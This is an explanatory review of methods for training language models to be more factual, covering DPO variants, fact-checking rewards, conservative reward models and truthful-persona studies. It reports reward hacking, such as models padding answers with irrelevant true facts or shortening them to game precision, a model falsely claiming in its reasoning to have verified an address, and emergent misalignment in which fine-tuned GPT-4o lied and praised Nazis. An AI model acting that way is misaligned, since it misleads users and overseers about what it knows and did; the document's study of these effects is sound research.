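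The model that supplies the probabilities also matters. In Srey and colleagues' tests, base models had an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for instruction-tuned models in their usual chat format. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that SFT gave Qwen3 4B well-calibrated confidence, but that reinforcement learning and DPO made its calibration worse. The DPO result is limited because the rejected answer on trivia and maths questions was always an empty text. Even so, both studies' results favour taking truth scores from a base or SFT model, as FactTune did. If a developer repeats the process in several rounds, the newly trained model may not be the best model for scoring its own next answers.

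## How preference training uses true and false answers

Once a score has ranked two answers, DPO needs only the texts and their order. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The quantity $r(y)$ is the log-ratio of an answer $y$, and it measures how much more or less probable that answer has become since training began. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, into a number between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how large the difference must be before the loss becomes small.

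Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training moves the log-ratio of the preferred answer to +2 and that of the rejected answer to −3. The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The bracket equals 2 − (−3) = 5, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.1 \times 5) = -\log 0.62$, or about 0.47. The strength of the next update from this pair is proportional to 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, down from 0.5 before training, so the pair changes the model less as the gap between its log-ratios grows.

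### What a rejected answer adds, and how both answers can lose

SFT raises the probability of a target answer and lowers everything else only because probabilities must sum to one. It never singles out a particular mistake. DPO does, as the gradient at the start of training shows in the derivation by Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

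The first term raises the probability of the preferred answer, as SFT would, and the second directly lowers the probability of the rejected one. If the model tends to say that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951, a rejected answer with that date trains the model against that specific error.

But the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 also give a loss of 0.47, although the preferred answer is then only 37% as probable as before. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the lost probability goes to answers outside the training pair. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of preferred answers also fell on test data.

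Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, where they reproduce it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In their explanation, a model scores each possible next word by comparing its internal state with a vector for that word, and a DPO step moves the state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Subtracting one vector from the other largely cancels what they have in common, and the remainder can point towards "Yes".

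Longer answers are most at risk when the model's internal states for the preferred and rejected answers are similar. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Leaving out the most similar pairs prevented the drop more effectively than adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers.

Razin and colleagues did not test factual answers, but two biographies that differ only in a birth year are nearly identical. Similarity isn't always harmful, since training on near-identical summaries improved consistency in an experiment by Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson.

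In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about facts. They trained models to prefer the true answer to a question over the false answers to which the model gave the highest probability. With DPO alone, Qwen3 4B's accuracy rose from 20.7% to 33.8% on a set of Wikidata facts but fell from 13.1% to 9.7% on PopQA. They argue that when a true answer starts with a very low probability, DPO widens the gap by lowering the probability of the false answer and does little to raise that of the true one. Adding the ordinary likelihood loss on true statements brought accuracy to 46.2% on the Wikidata facts and 37.7% on PopQA. That loss alone gave 37.4% and 30.0%, so training against false answers did help when combined with a loss that supported the true ones.

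### When a good answer contains errors

The log-probability of a long answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, so DPO pushes all of them in the same direction. If the preferred biography has eight true sentences and two false ones, and the rejected biography has five of each, plain DPO trains the model towards two false sentences and away from five true ones.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, remove those sentences from the calculation:

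1. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes several answers to each question.
2. ANAH-v2, a model trained to detect false statements, marks each sentence as true or false.
3. The answer with the highest share of true sentences becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the lowest share becomes the rejected one. The method drops a pair if the preferred answer has no true sentence or the rejected answer has no false one.
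4. Training uses the DPO loss, but counts only the true sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the rejected answer.

If $r(s_i)$ is the log-ratio of sentence $s_i$, given the prompt and the sentences before it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{\substack{s_i \in y_w \\ \text{true}}} r(s_i) - \beta \sum_{\substack{s_j \in y_l \\ \text{false}}} r(s_j)\right)$$

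For the two biographies, this keeps eight true and five false sentences and ignores the other seven. The ignored sentences still serve as context, so the model may learn a true sentence as the continuation of a false one.

The test had 177 questions on topics absent from the training data. ANAH-v2 counted sentences over the whole test, while FActScore counted claims per answer.

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | True / false sentences | ANAH-v2 score | Correct / false claims | FActScore |
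|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 461 / 476 | 49.2% | 5.95 / 21.29 | 19.4% |
| Plain DPO | 447 / 206 | 68.4% | 5.71 / 18.98 | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 548 / 161 | 77.5% | 5.90 / 18.59 | 25.6% |

When scored with ANAH-v2, which was also used to choose the training pairs, Mask-DPO is a strict improvement, and the mask adds nine points to plain DPO. On FActScore, which wasn't used in training, the whole method gains six points, two of them from the mask, and the number of correct claims doesn't rise. The model became more accurate largely by saying less. On biographies, false claims per answer fell from 31.57 to 15.24, and correct ones fell from 16.83 to 12.16.

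Gu and colleagues also changed where the pairs came from. Pairs written by another model, InternLM2 7B, gave an ANAH-v2 score of 59.4%. When Llama wrote the preferred answers with a reference document in the prompt and the rejected ones without it, the score was 39.4%, below the untrained model's. FLAME's pilot study had found a similar drop, which this experiment helps explain. The mask removed the sentences marked false from the preferred answers, so those errors can't be the main cause. The trained model wrote about 2,200 sentences on the test instead of about 700, which fits the explanation that such pairs teach a model to imitate detail it can't recall.

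### More topics or more questions

The full Mask-DPO training set had 2,682 topics with three questions each. Gu and colleagues reduced it in two ways to find out which kind of variety matters.

| Share of the data | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| Two thirds | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| All | 77.5% | 77.5% |

For the same amount of data, covering more topics worked better, by 4.0 points with a third of the data and 1.5 with two thirds. These comparisons within each row are better evidence than the faster climb in scores as topics are added, which Gu and colleagues emphasise. Both columns end with the same model, so the one that starts lower has to climb faster.

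They theorize that a model stores topics in something like a network, in which it easily confuses neighbouring topics, and that correcting one also helps its neighbours. In support, they trained Llama once on the half of the topics nearest to the test topics and once on the furthest half. The nearest half gave 73.4% and the furthest 68.9% when they measured distance with Llama's own representations. With representations from other models, the gap was less than one point, about the same as between two random halves.

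They also argue that the training changed what the model knows. As evidence, they took the most accurate of up to 256 sampled answers to each question. The trained model stayed ahead (94.1% compared with 81.0%), although the gap shrank from 23 points with one sample to 13. A model that had only learned to leave out doubtful sentences would probably also stay ahead, because the test measures the share of true sentences, not the number of them.

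### Labelling sentences without pairs

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, which makes it awkward to apply to single sentences. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, instead use Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each text. If $r$ is a text's log-ratio and $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the model has moved from its frozen copy on average, training increases

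$$v = \begin{cases}\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if the text is desirable}\\ \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

FactAlign applies this twice to every answer, once to the whole answer and once to its individual sentences. The whole answer is desirable if its F1 at 100 claims exceeds 0.75. A sentence is desirable only if Wikipedia supports all of its claims, and the earlier sentences count as part of its prompt. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sentence}}$. Mask-DPO ignores a false sentence in a good answer, but FactAlign's sentence loss makes the model less likely to write it. Training runs for three rounds, and the newly trained model writes new answers for each round.

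The test prompts asked for as much detail as possible. The counts of supported and unsupported claims below are calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | F1 at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, before | 77.4% | about 52 | about 15 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2B, after | 79.6% | about 108 | about 28 | 86.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini, before | 74.4% | about 61 | about 21 | 66.9 |
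| Phi-3 Mini, after | 78.3% | about 84 | about 23 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 71.9% | about 87 | about 34 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 78.5% | about 104 | about 29 | 87.3 |

Gemma's F1 rose by 25 points mainly because its answers doubled in length, and its unsupported claims nearly doubled too. Only Llama made both more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones. The effect is the reverse of Mask-DPO's on biographies, largely because of how answers are scored. Mask-DPO selects answers by precision alone, while a short answer can't reach an F1 of 0.75 when the target is 100 claims.

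The sentence labels seem useful. Without them, Gemma's precision after one round of training fell from 78.4% to 73.3%, and its F1 fell from 77.1 to 73.1. Removing the general preference data did more damage, reducing F1 to 61.3 and causing the model to repeat itself often.

General preference data alone raised F1 to 68.9 but cut precision from 77.4% to 69.9%. Huang and Chen also trained on half of their 38 topics. Compared with general data alone, adding the factuality data raised F1 by seven points on those topics and four on the others. Amatya and colleagues confirmed a gain in the released model but didn't get one when they retrained it.

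### When people prefer the false answer

Sentence labels don't help if the preference pair ranks a false answer above a true one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who prefers a confident answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, "its largest and most iconic city", to a plain "Canberra". Ordinary DPO would then train the model to favour the Sydney answer.

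F-DPO starts with about 80,000 pairs from a general preference dataset. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual ($h = 0$) or hallucinated ($h = 1$), and the method swaps the two answers in any pair where the preferred one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. A language model creates more pairs with a clear difference by rewriting correct answers to include two or three subtle errors while still sounding fluent and confident. The final set has 20,000 pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer, 15,000 with two factual answers and 10,000 with two hallucinated answers.

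The loss also includes a margin. If $m$ is the difference between the two log-ratios, F-DPO uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[m - \lambda(h_l - h_w)]\big)$$

The term in $\lambda$ applies only when the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one isn't. Chaduvula and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100. In the worked pair, where $m$ is 5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, this changes the quantity inside $\sigma$ from 0.5 to −9.5. The strength of the update rises from 0.38 to almost 1 and stays above 0.95 until the log-ratios are about 70 apart. Training therefore keeps separating the true answer from the false one at nearly full strength, long after the updates in ordinary DPO would have become weak.

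Chaduvula and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of answers to which GPT-4o-mini gives less than 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Training | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.424 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.302 | 0.080 | 0.092 |
| DPO with swapped pairs | 0.280 | 0.036 | 0.064 |
| Margin only | 0.150 | 0.032 | 0.088 |
| Swapped pairs and margin | 0.084 | 0.008 | 0.068 |

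Qwen3 8B had the largest fall among seven models, from 0.424 to 0.084, and most of that fall comes from the margin. Gemma 2 2B did slightly worse after training, going from 0.098 to 0.116.

There are good reasons to doubt that the fall in hallucination rate measures truth alone. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, and its labelling instructions counted vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated. In a published example, GPT-4o-mini gave 1 out of 10 for factuality to an answer that went along with a request to crack an agency's encryption, and 9 to F-DPO's refusal, so some of the improvement may be better safety behaviour. On the 805 general requests of AlpacaEval, Qwen3 8B's hallucination rate rose from 0.017 to 0.030, and its helpfulness fell slightly. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which are scored without the judge, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5 14B's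 accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

### Mixing factuality with helpfulness

F-DPO combines truth and general preference in one set of pairs, while FLAME uses a separate set for each. After FLAME's SFT stage, the model writes four answers to each request and scores them from 1 to 5 for how well they follow the instruction. The best and worst form a helpfulness pair. If the request is factual, a separate checker also scores the answers by the share of their claims that Wikipedia passages support, and the most and least accurate form a factuality pair. FLAME drops this pair if its two answers' helpfulness scores differ by more than 0.5, so that the model doesn't learn to be accurate but unhelpful. This process produced 18,603 helpfulness pairs and 4,211 factuality pairs.

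Lin and colleagues published these results for Llama-2 70B. The win rate compares each model with the one in the first row, and the last column covers the 241 fact-seeking requests in the general test.

| SFT stage | Preference pairs | Win rate | Biographies: correct / false claims | Precision | Fact-seeking requests: correct / false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | – | 24.6 / 35.0 | 42.3% | 22.9 / 34.6 |
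| Ordinary | Both | 51.7% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 44.9% | 23.1 / 28.7 |
| FLAME | Helpfulness | 50.4% | 24.0 / 28.7 | 46.3% | 21.6 / 28.8 |
| FLAME | Both | 51.2% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 47.9% | 24.1 / 25.5 |

The full method produces more correct claims and fewer false ones than ordinary training. On biographies, nearly all of the reduction in false claims came from the SFT stage, and the factuality pairs then mainly added correct claims. On the fact-seeking requests, the pairs both added correct claims and reduced false ones.

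Even so, the preference stage lowered precision on biographies from 49.5% to 47.9%, because it added about six correct claims and nine false ones. The factuality pairs limited the harm of preference training but did not eliminate it. The win rate was much lower in the rebuild by Amatya and colleagues.

Separate pairs may not be essential. Lin and colleagues also started from ordinary SFT and chose pairs by the sum of the two scores. Precision was 45.1% and the win rate 50.1%, compared with 44.9% and 51.7% for separate pairs, and both differences are small enough to be noise. Restricting the factuality pairs to factual requests mattered more. Making them for every request raised precision to 46.8% but lowered the win rate to 46.8%.

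### Which false answers to reject

The more factual answer in a pair tends to be shorter, because it leaves out false statements. For its DPO baseline, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) therefore used only pairs in which the answers were within about 10% of each other in length and differed in precision by more than 0.1. Without the limit on length difference, a model can learn to write much shorter answers.

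A model's own answers are useful as rejected examples because they contain the errors that training needs to suppress, but some of them may be correct. Yamamoto and Kawahara first taught Llama 3 8B Instruct the contents of 265 articles and stories, then used DPO to train it to prefer reference answers over its own. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct. They differed from the reference answers mainly in length and wording, so DPO suppressed correct knowledge to change the style.

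Accuracy on questions about the texts was 56.2% before DPO. With the usual settings, DPO lowered it to 52.8% at best, and lower learning rates brought it back to about 56%. Yamamoto and Kawahara then used a judge model to find the pairs whose rejected answer was correct. They reversed these pairs, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one, and gave them half weight. With twice as many reversed pairs as normal ones, the pushes towards and away from the reference style cancel at the start of training, leaving the difference in facts. Accuracy rose to 59.2%.

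The contrast was sharper on facts that change over time, where 85% of the rejected answers were correct. Plain DPO reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, and the corrected version raised it to 98.2%. Dropping the pairs whose rejected answer was correct did not produce the same gain on the questions about the texts, where accuracy reached only 56.5%, because the remaining pairs still taught the model to copy the reference style.

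Invented false answers avoid this problem if they are edited copies of the true answer, because the style stays the same and the label is fairly certain. They have two possible drawbacks. The model may never have been likely to make the invented error, in which case training against it achieves little. Razin and colleagues also found that when the rejected answer is nearly a copy of the preferred one, training is most likely to make both less probable.

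Only *Teaching with Lies* (2025) compares the two sources directly. Llama 3.2 3B did better when trained with carefully selected invented answers than with its own failed ones, but the task was to detect hallucinations in text, not to answer questions. F-DPO mixed invented answers with existing ones and didn't test the effect of the invented ones separately. Gu and colleagues got better results with the model's own answers than with another model's, but they changed the preferred and rejected answers together. The evidence therefore doesn't establish which source is better for factual answering. It more strongly supports checking that each rejected answer is false, whatever its source.

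## Rewarding factual answers during training

A fixed set of preference pairs contains only answers collected before training. As DPO changes the model, the model stops making some of the errors in those pairs and may start making others that they don't cover. On-policy reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring answers the model has just written. FactAlign partly addresses it with three rounds of new answers.

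Scoring new answers during training makes flaws in the scorer more dangerous, because the model can move towards whatever the scorer overrates, including kinds of answer it almost never gave before. This is called reward hacking. With fixed pairs, a flaw can only mislabel existing answers. The scorer also has to be fast. VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer. Meta's *Learning to Reason for Factuality* cut this to under five seconds by running the extraction, search and checking steps in parallel, though scoring alone still used 32 high-end GPUs.

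### Why precision alone favours saying less

A model writing a biography might have 15 facts it could include, with a 95% chance of being right about each of five, 80% about each of another five and 50% about each of the rest. Its expected precision is 75% if it states all 15, 87.5% if it leaves out the five least certain, and 95% if it states only the five most certain, or just one of them. A reward for precision alone therefore gives the model no incentive to add a fact it is less sure of, however useful that fact would be to the reader.

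An all-or-nothing reward strengthens the incentive to write shorter answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave a reward of 1 to answers with no unsupported sentences and 0 to all others. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being supported, a ten-sentence answer earns the reward 60% of the time and a twenty-sentence answer only 36%. Training on this reward raised Qwen3 4B's share of fully supported answers from 21% to 41%, but its answers shrank from 16.0 factual sentences to 11.7. An 8B reasoning model's answers shrank from 19.4 to 8.6. Both models also covered fewer of the points a good answer should contain and did worse at creative writing.

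### Paying for precision, detail and relevance

The Meta researchers tried to close these loopholes with a reward that has three parts. If an answer makes $T$ claims and web search supports $S$ of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\, w$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second rewards detail. The third rewards relevance, with $w$ equal to 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one by the starting model, and 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the weights on detail and relevance. An answer that doesn't separate its reasoning from its final text in the required format gets a reward of −1, regardless of its content.

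As Amatya and colleagues point out, the 1 added to the denominator makes this term reward extra claims at equal precision, even when $\lambda$ is zero. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 earns 8/11 = 0.73, while one with 16 out of 20 earns 16/21 = 0.76, even though both have a precision of 80%. Adding a claim raises the term's expected value if the claim's chance of being supported is above $S/(1+T)$. For the answer with 8 out of 10, that threshold is 0.73, so adding a claim with a 75% chance raises the expected value but lowers the expected precision.

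This term helps discourage very short answers. In the imagined biography, one sure fact scores 0.48 on average, the surest five score 0.79, the surest ten score 0.80 and all 15 score 0.70, so the ten-fact version is now best. But the term also rewards padding. If the model adds ten true but irrelevant facts to the answer that got 8 of 10 facts right, the term rises by 0.13 to 18/21 = 0.86. With $\mu$ at 0.1, this gain outweighs the 0.1 penalty for losing the relevance comparison.

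The researchers saw this kind of padding in early runs. When they asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but told the reader almost nothing about Wildes.

### Comparison with SFT and DPO

The main experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason before answering:

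1. Llama 4 wrote 7,000 questions that call for factual answers, using real user prompts and factuality test prompts as examples. The researchers set aside 3,000 for SFT and 4,000 for the later stage.
2. With two worked examples in its prompt, the starting model wrote ten responses to each SFT question, and the response with the highest precision became the target.
3. For the DPO version, the starting model wrote ten responses to each of the other questions. These gave about 3,700 pairs that differed in precision but had similar lengths.
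4. For the on-policy version, the SFT model wrote four responses to each question as it trained. The update used each response's reward minus the average of the four.

The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the starting model |
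|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | not given | 51.0% |
| SFT and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | not given | 37.8% |
| On-policy, precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| On-policy, precision and detail ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| On-policy, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| On-policy, all three ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
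| On-policy, all three ($\lambda$ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The researchers chose the version rewarded for precision and relevance as their main model. It halved unsupported claims and added more than five supported ones per answer, which is a strict improvement in Tian and colleagues' sense, and its answers were no less helpful. On biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1% and supported claims from 10.3 to 14.8.

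Its precision is almost the same as DPO's, but it has a large lead in helpfulness. Its reward included relevance, which the DPO pairs took no account of, so the lead may not come only from using fresh answers instead of fixed pairs. The closest comparison is the run that used only the precision term, which beat DPO by about two points of precision and six points of preference. Adding the relevance term raised preference by another 11 points. About two thirds of the lead in helpfulness therefore seems to come from rewarding relevance, and DPO pairs chosen partly for relevance might have recovered some of it.

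The paper reports that optimising only for factuality can make answers much shorter, but in this table the precision-only run produced more supported claims than the starting model. The added 1 in the denominator may explain part of this. Relevance fell, and adding a detail term without a relevance term reduced it further. The model with the highest precision in the table, 74.5%, did worst in GPT-4o's judgments because it had learned to include general statements that were true but irrelevant.

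Sample answers about New York's Bellevue Hospital show what the training changed. The starting model named a false founder, made up the number of yearly emergency visits and listed the philosopher W. V. Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left these out and added the hospital's address. In its reasoning, it wrote of the address, "This information should be correct, as I've verified it before", although it had no way to look anything up. The reward checks only the final answer, so it did nothing to discourage this false claim in the reasoning.

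The researchers used VeriScore both to compute the training reward and to score the test answers. They ran it with different models in training and testing, which makes it less likely that the trained model exploited one checker's quirks, but no human checked the answers. Amatya and colleagues used about a tenth as much training and did not reproduce the gains.

### Checklists instead of claim counts

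A reward based on the number of supported claims gives trivial facts the same weight as central ones. Wang and colleagues instead had language models write a checklist of required and optional points for each question. Their best compromise gave half the reward for a fully supported answer, 40% for coverage of the checklist and 10% for relevance. With this reward, Qwen3 4B gave fully supported answers 27% of the time, up from 21%, and the number of factual sentences per answer rose from 16.0 to 24.9.

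They also tested a reward modelled on Meta's that replaced precision with the all-or-nothing support score. Qwen's answers stayed long, but the 8B model's shrank to 8.9 factual sentences, almost as few as with the support score alone. The bonuses for detail and relevance were too small to offset the risk of losing the whole support score to one bad sentence.

Rewarding coverage alone causes the opposite problem. When the checklist was the only reward, Qwen's answers grew to 36.0 factual sentences, and the share of fully supported answers fell to 10%. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) improved a coverage reward by also requiring each part of an answer to be necessary and correct. On medical questions, the model's answers became shorter while covering about as much, and they were preferred to the starting model's answers 68.0% of the time, up from 10.6%.

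Wang and colleagues found that none of their rewards helped with biographies written from memory, where almost no answer was fully supported before or after training. They attribute this to the models not knowing the facts, which training with the rewards didn't teach them.

### When the reward model also guesses

When searching the web to check every answer is impractical, developers can train a reward model to predict the result of a fact-check. But the reward model falls back on a default guess when a claim is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues found that this guess follows the labels of the unfamiliar claims in its training data. If those claims were all labeled true, or all labeled false, the reward model scored new unfamiliar claims the same way.

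They argue that a reward model does more harm when it overestimates the chance that a fact is true than when it underestimates it. Their reward adds 2 points for each correct fact and subtracts 3 for each incorrect one, so a fact is worth stating if its chance of being true is above 60%. If the real chance is 30%, stating the fact should earn 2 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.5 points on average. But if the reward model estimates the chance at 70%, it gives +0.5 points, and training encourages the language model to make up similar facts. Underestimating the chance only teaches the language model to leave out something true.

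A *conservative* reward model avoids giving high scores to unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues built one by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on answers the same model had written, with each fact labelled by FActScore. When Llama 2 writes about unfamiliar topics, most of its claims are false, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. They compared it with a standard reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers, labelled the same way. Many of those answers contained true facts that were unfamiliar to Llama 2, so the standard model learned that unfamiliar claims are often true.

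Kang and colleagues trained each reward model on 10,000 labelled examples per task. They then used these models to train Llama 2 7B with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, on biographies and on plots of books and films.

| Share of true facts | SFT | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative reward stated at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones, at every level of unfamiliarity. It gave vaguer answers about obscure subjects. For the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model named a town, two characters and their actors, while the conservative-reward model wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

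The comparison doesn't isolate caution as the cause. Answers by Llama 2 also resemble the ones the reward model scored during training, so the conservative version may have been more accurate on them. The SFT targets were the first sentences of Wikipedia articles, so these answers are much shorter than the biographies in most other experiments.

### Rewards for short questions with known answers

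If every training question has a reference answer, the reward can check the answer directly and also use other signals. In *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), the reward adds three parts:

- **Format:** +1 if the response separates reasoning from answer as required, −1 if it doesn't.
- **Answer:** +2 if correct, +1 for a refusal, −1 if wrong.
- **Reasoning:** the share of factual claims in the reasoning that reference texts support, from 0 to 1.

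The third part is meant to stop a model from reaching a right answer through invented facts, and Meta's reward does not check for this. Under the answer score alone, attempting a question raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above two thirds.

On 300 SimpleQA questions, wrong answers from a 7B reasoning model fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The number of correct answers stayed at about five (1.7%), so the whole reduction in errors came from refusing. The reward for refusing mattered much more than the reasoning score. When Ren and colleagues gave refusals −1 instead of +1, errors were 78.7%, close to the original 78.0%. Removing the reasoning score made little difference on SimpleQA, where errors were 60.7%, and lowered errors on a Chinese version of the test from 58.3% to 41.0%.

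*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's uncertainty. The model answers each training question six times. It counts as having the knowledge if at least one answer is correct, and as "honest" if all six mean the same thing, although this measures consistency more than honesty. The two tests give four knowledge states. *FAITH* adds a description of the state to the prompt, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 2, 1, −1 or −2 depending on the state.

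As the formula is written, this second part depends only on the question's state, so it adds the same amount to every answer to that question. It therefore can't favor a correct answer over a wrong one, or a refusal over a guess. The reward also had a small effect in the published results. On questions where Llama 3 8B had the knowledge, it answered 61.5% correctly after ordinary SFT and 72.3% after SFT with the knowledge state in the prompt. Reinforcement learning raised this to 73.8%, and a separate model that corrected answers using retrieved text raised it to 74.3%.

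## What a model learns from false training examples

Reinforcement learning gives a false answer a low reward, and preference training puts it in the rejected half of a pair, so both push the model away from it. But a false statement can also appear in training without a penalty, for example in a text that wrongly says Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951. If this is the target answer, SFT raises its probability just as it would for a true one. If the text adds that the claim is false, training raises the probability of both the claim and the label, and only an experiment can show whether the model then treats the claim as true. If the text instead corrects the year, and the error and correction are both in the target answer, the model learns to make the mistake and then correct it. It learns only the correction if the error is in the prompt, which the SFT loss usually leaves out.

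Most studies use training examples with false target answers, and some use text labelled as false. Apparently no study has directly tested examples in which an error is followed by its correction. The closest evidence comes from replacing wrong answers with right ones.

### The truthful-speaker hypothesis

Training a model on a false answer might teach it more than that one falsehood. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) note that web text comes from many sources with their own beliefs and styles. Reliable sources, such as the BBC and the New York Times, tend to agree on facts and write in similar ways. Joshi and colleagues call such a group a persona. A model can predict text better if it infers which persona produced it. If they are right, fine-tuning on true answers in one subject could make a model answer as a truthful speaker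 would in every subject, without teaching it any facts about the others.

To test this, they fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA, with either true or false answers as targets. They then tested it on the other 164 questions and on 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark. They also trained two control models on the same number of ordinary questions and answers. The table shows the share of truthful answers.

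| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA, true answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| TruthfulQA, false answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO (web search questions) | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Truthfulness also rose on categories that the researchers left out of training, such as conspiracy theories and superstitions. Training on a fifth of the data worked about as well as training on all of it. Both results make sense if training selects a way of answering that the model already has.

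But the model may have just learned to answer "no." Many TruthfulQA questions assume something false, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer. On the second benchmark, where that habit might help less, the gain from training on true answers was only 5 points, with a margin of error of about 10. The loss from training on false answers was 23 points, well outside that margin. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the effect of false answers spreads to other subjects than that the effect of true answers does. Accurate answers don't guarantee a more truthful model either, since training on TriviaQA's answers made the model less truthful. Joshi and colleagues expected no gain from trivia, because most trivia questions have no popular false answer that would distinguish a truthful speaker from an untruthful one, but that doesn't explain the drop.

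Their second test used a small transformer trained from scratch on arithmetic. Each equation named its speaker, and each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. When some speakers in the data were truthful about every operator, the model predicted that a similar speaker would be truthful about an operator that speaker hadn't used in training. When every speaker was truthful about some operators and not others, the model showed no such pattern, although the data still contained all the true answers. Probes could also read both the true and the false answer from the model's internal state, whichever speaker it was imitating. Real text doesn't label its speakers as this data did, but if large models work the same way, fine-tuning only has to change which answer the model picks.

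### Wrong advice changes behaviour in other subjects

Narrow training can have broad effects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

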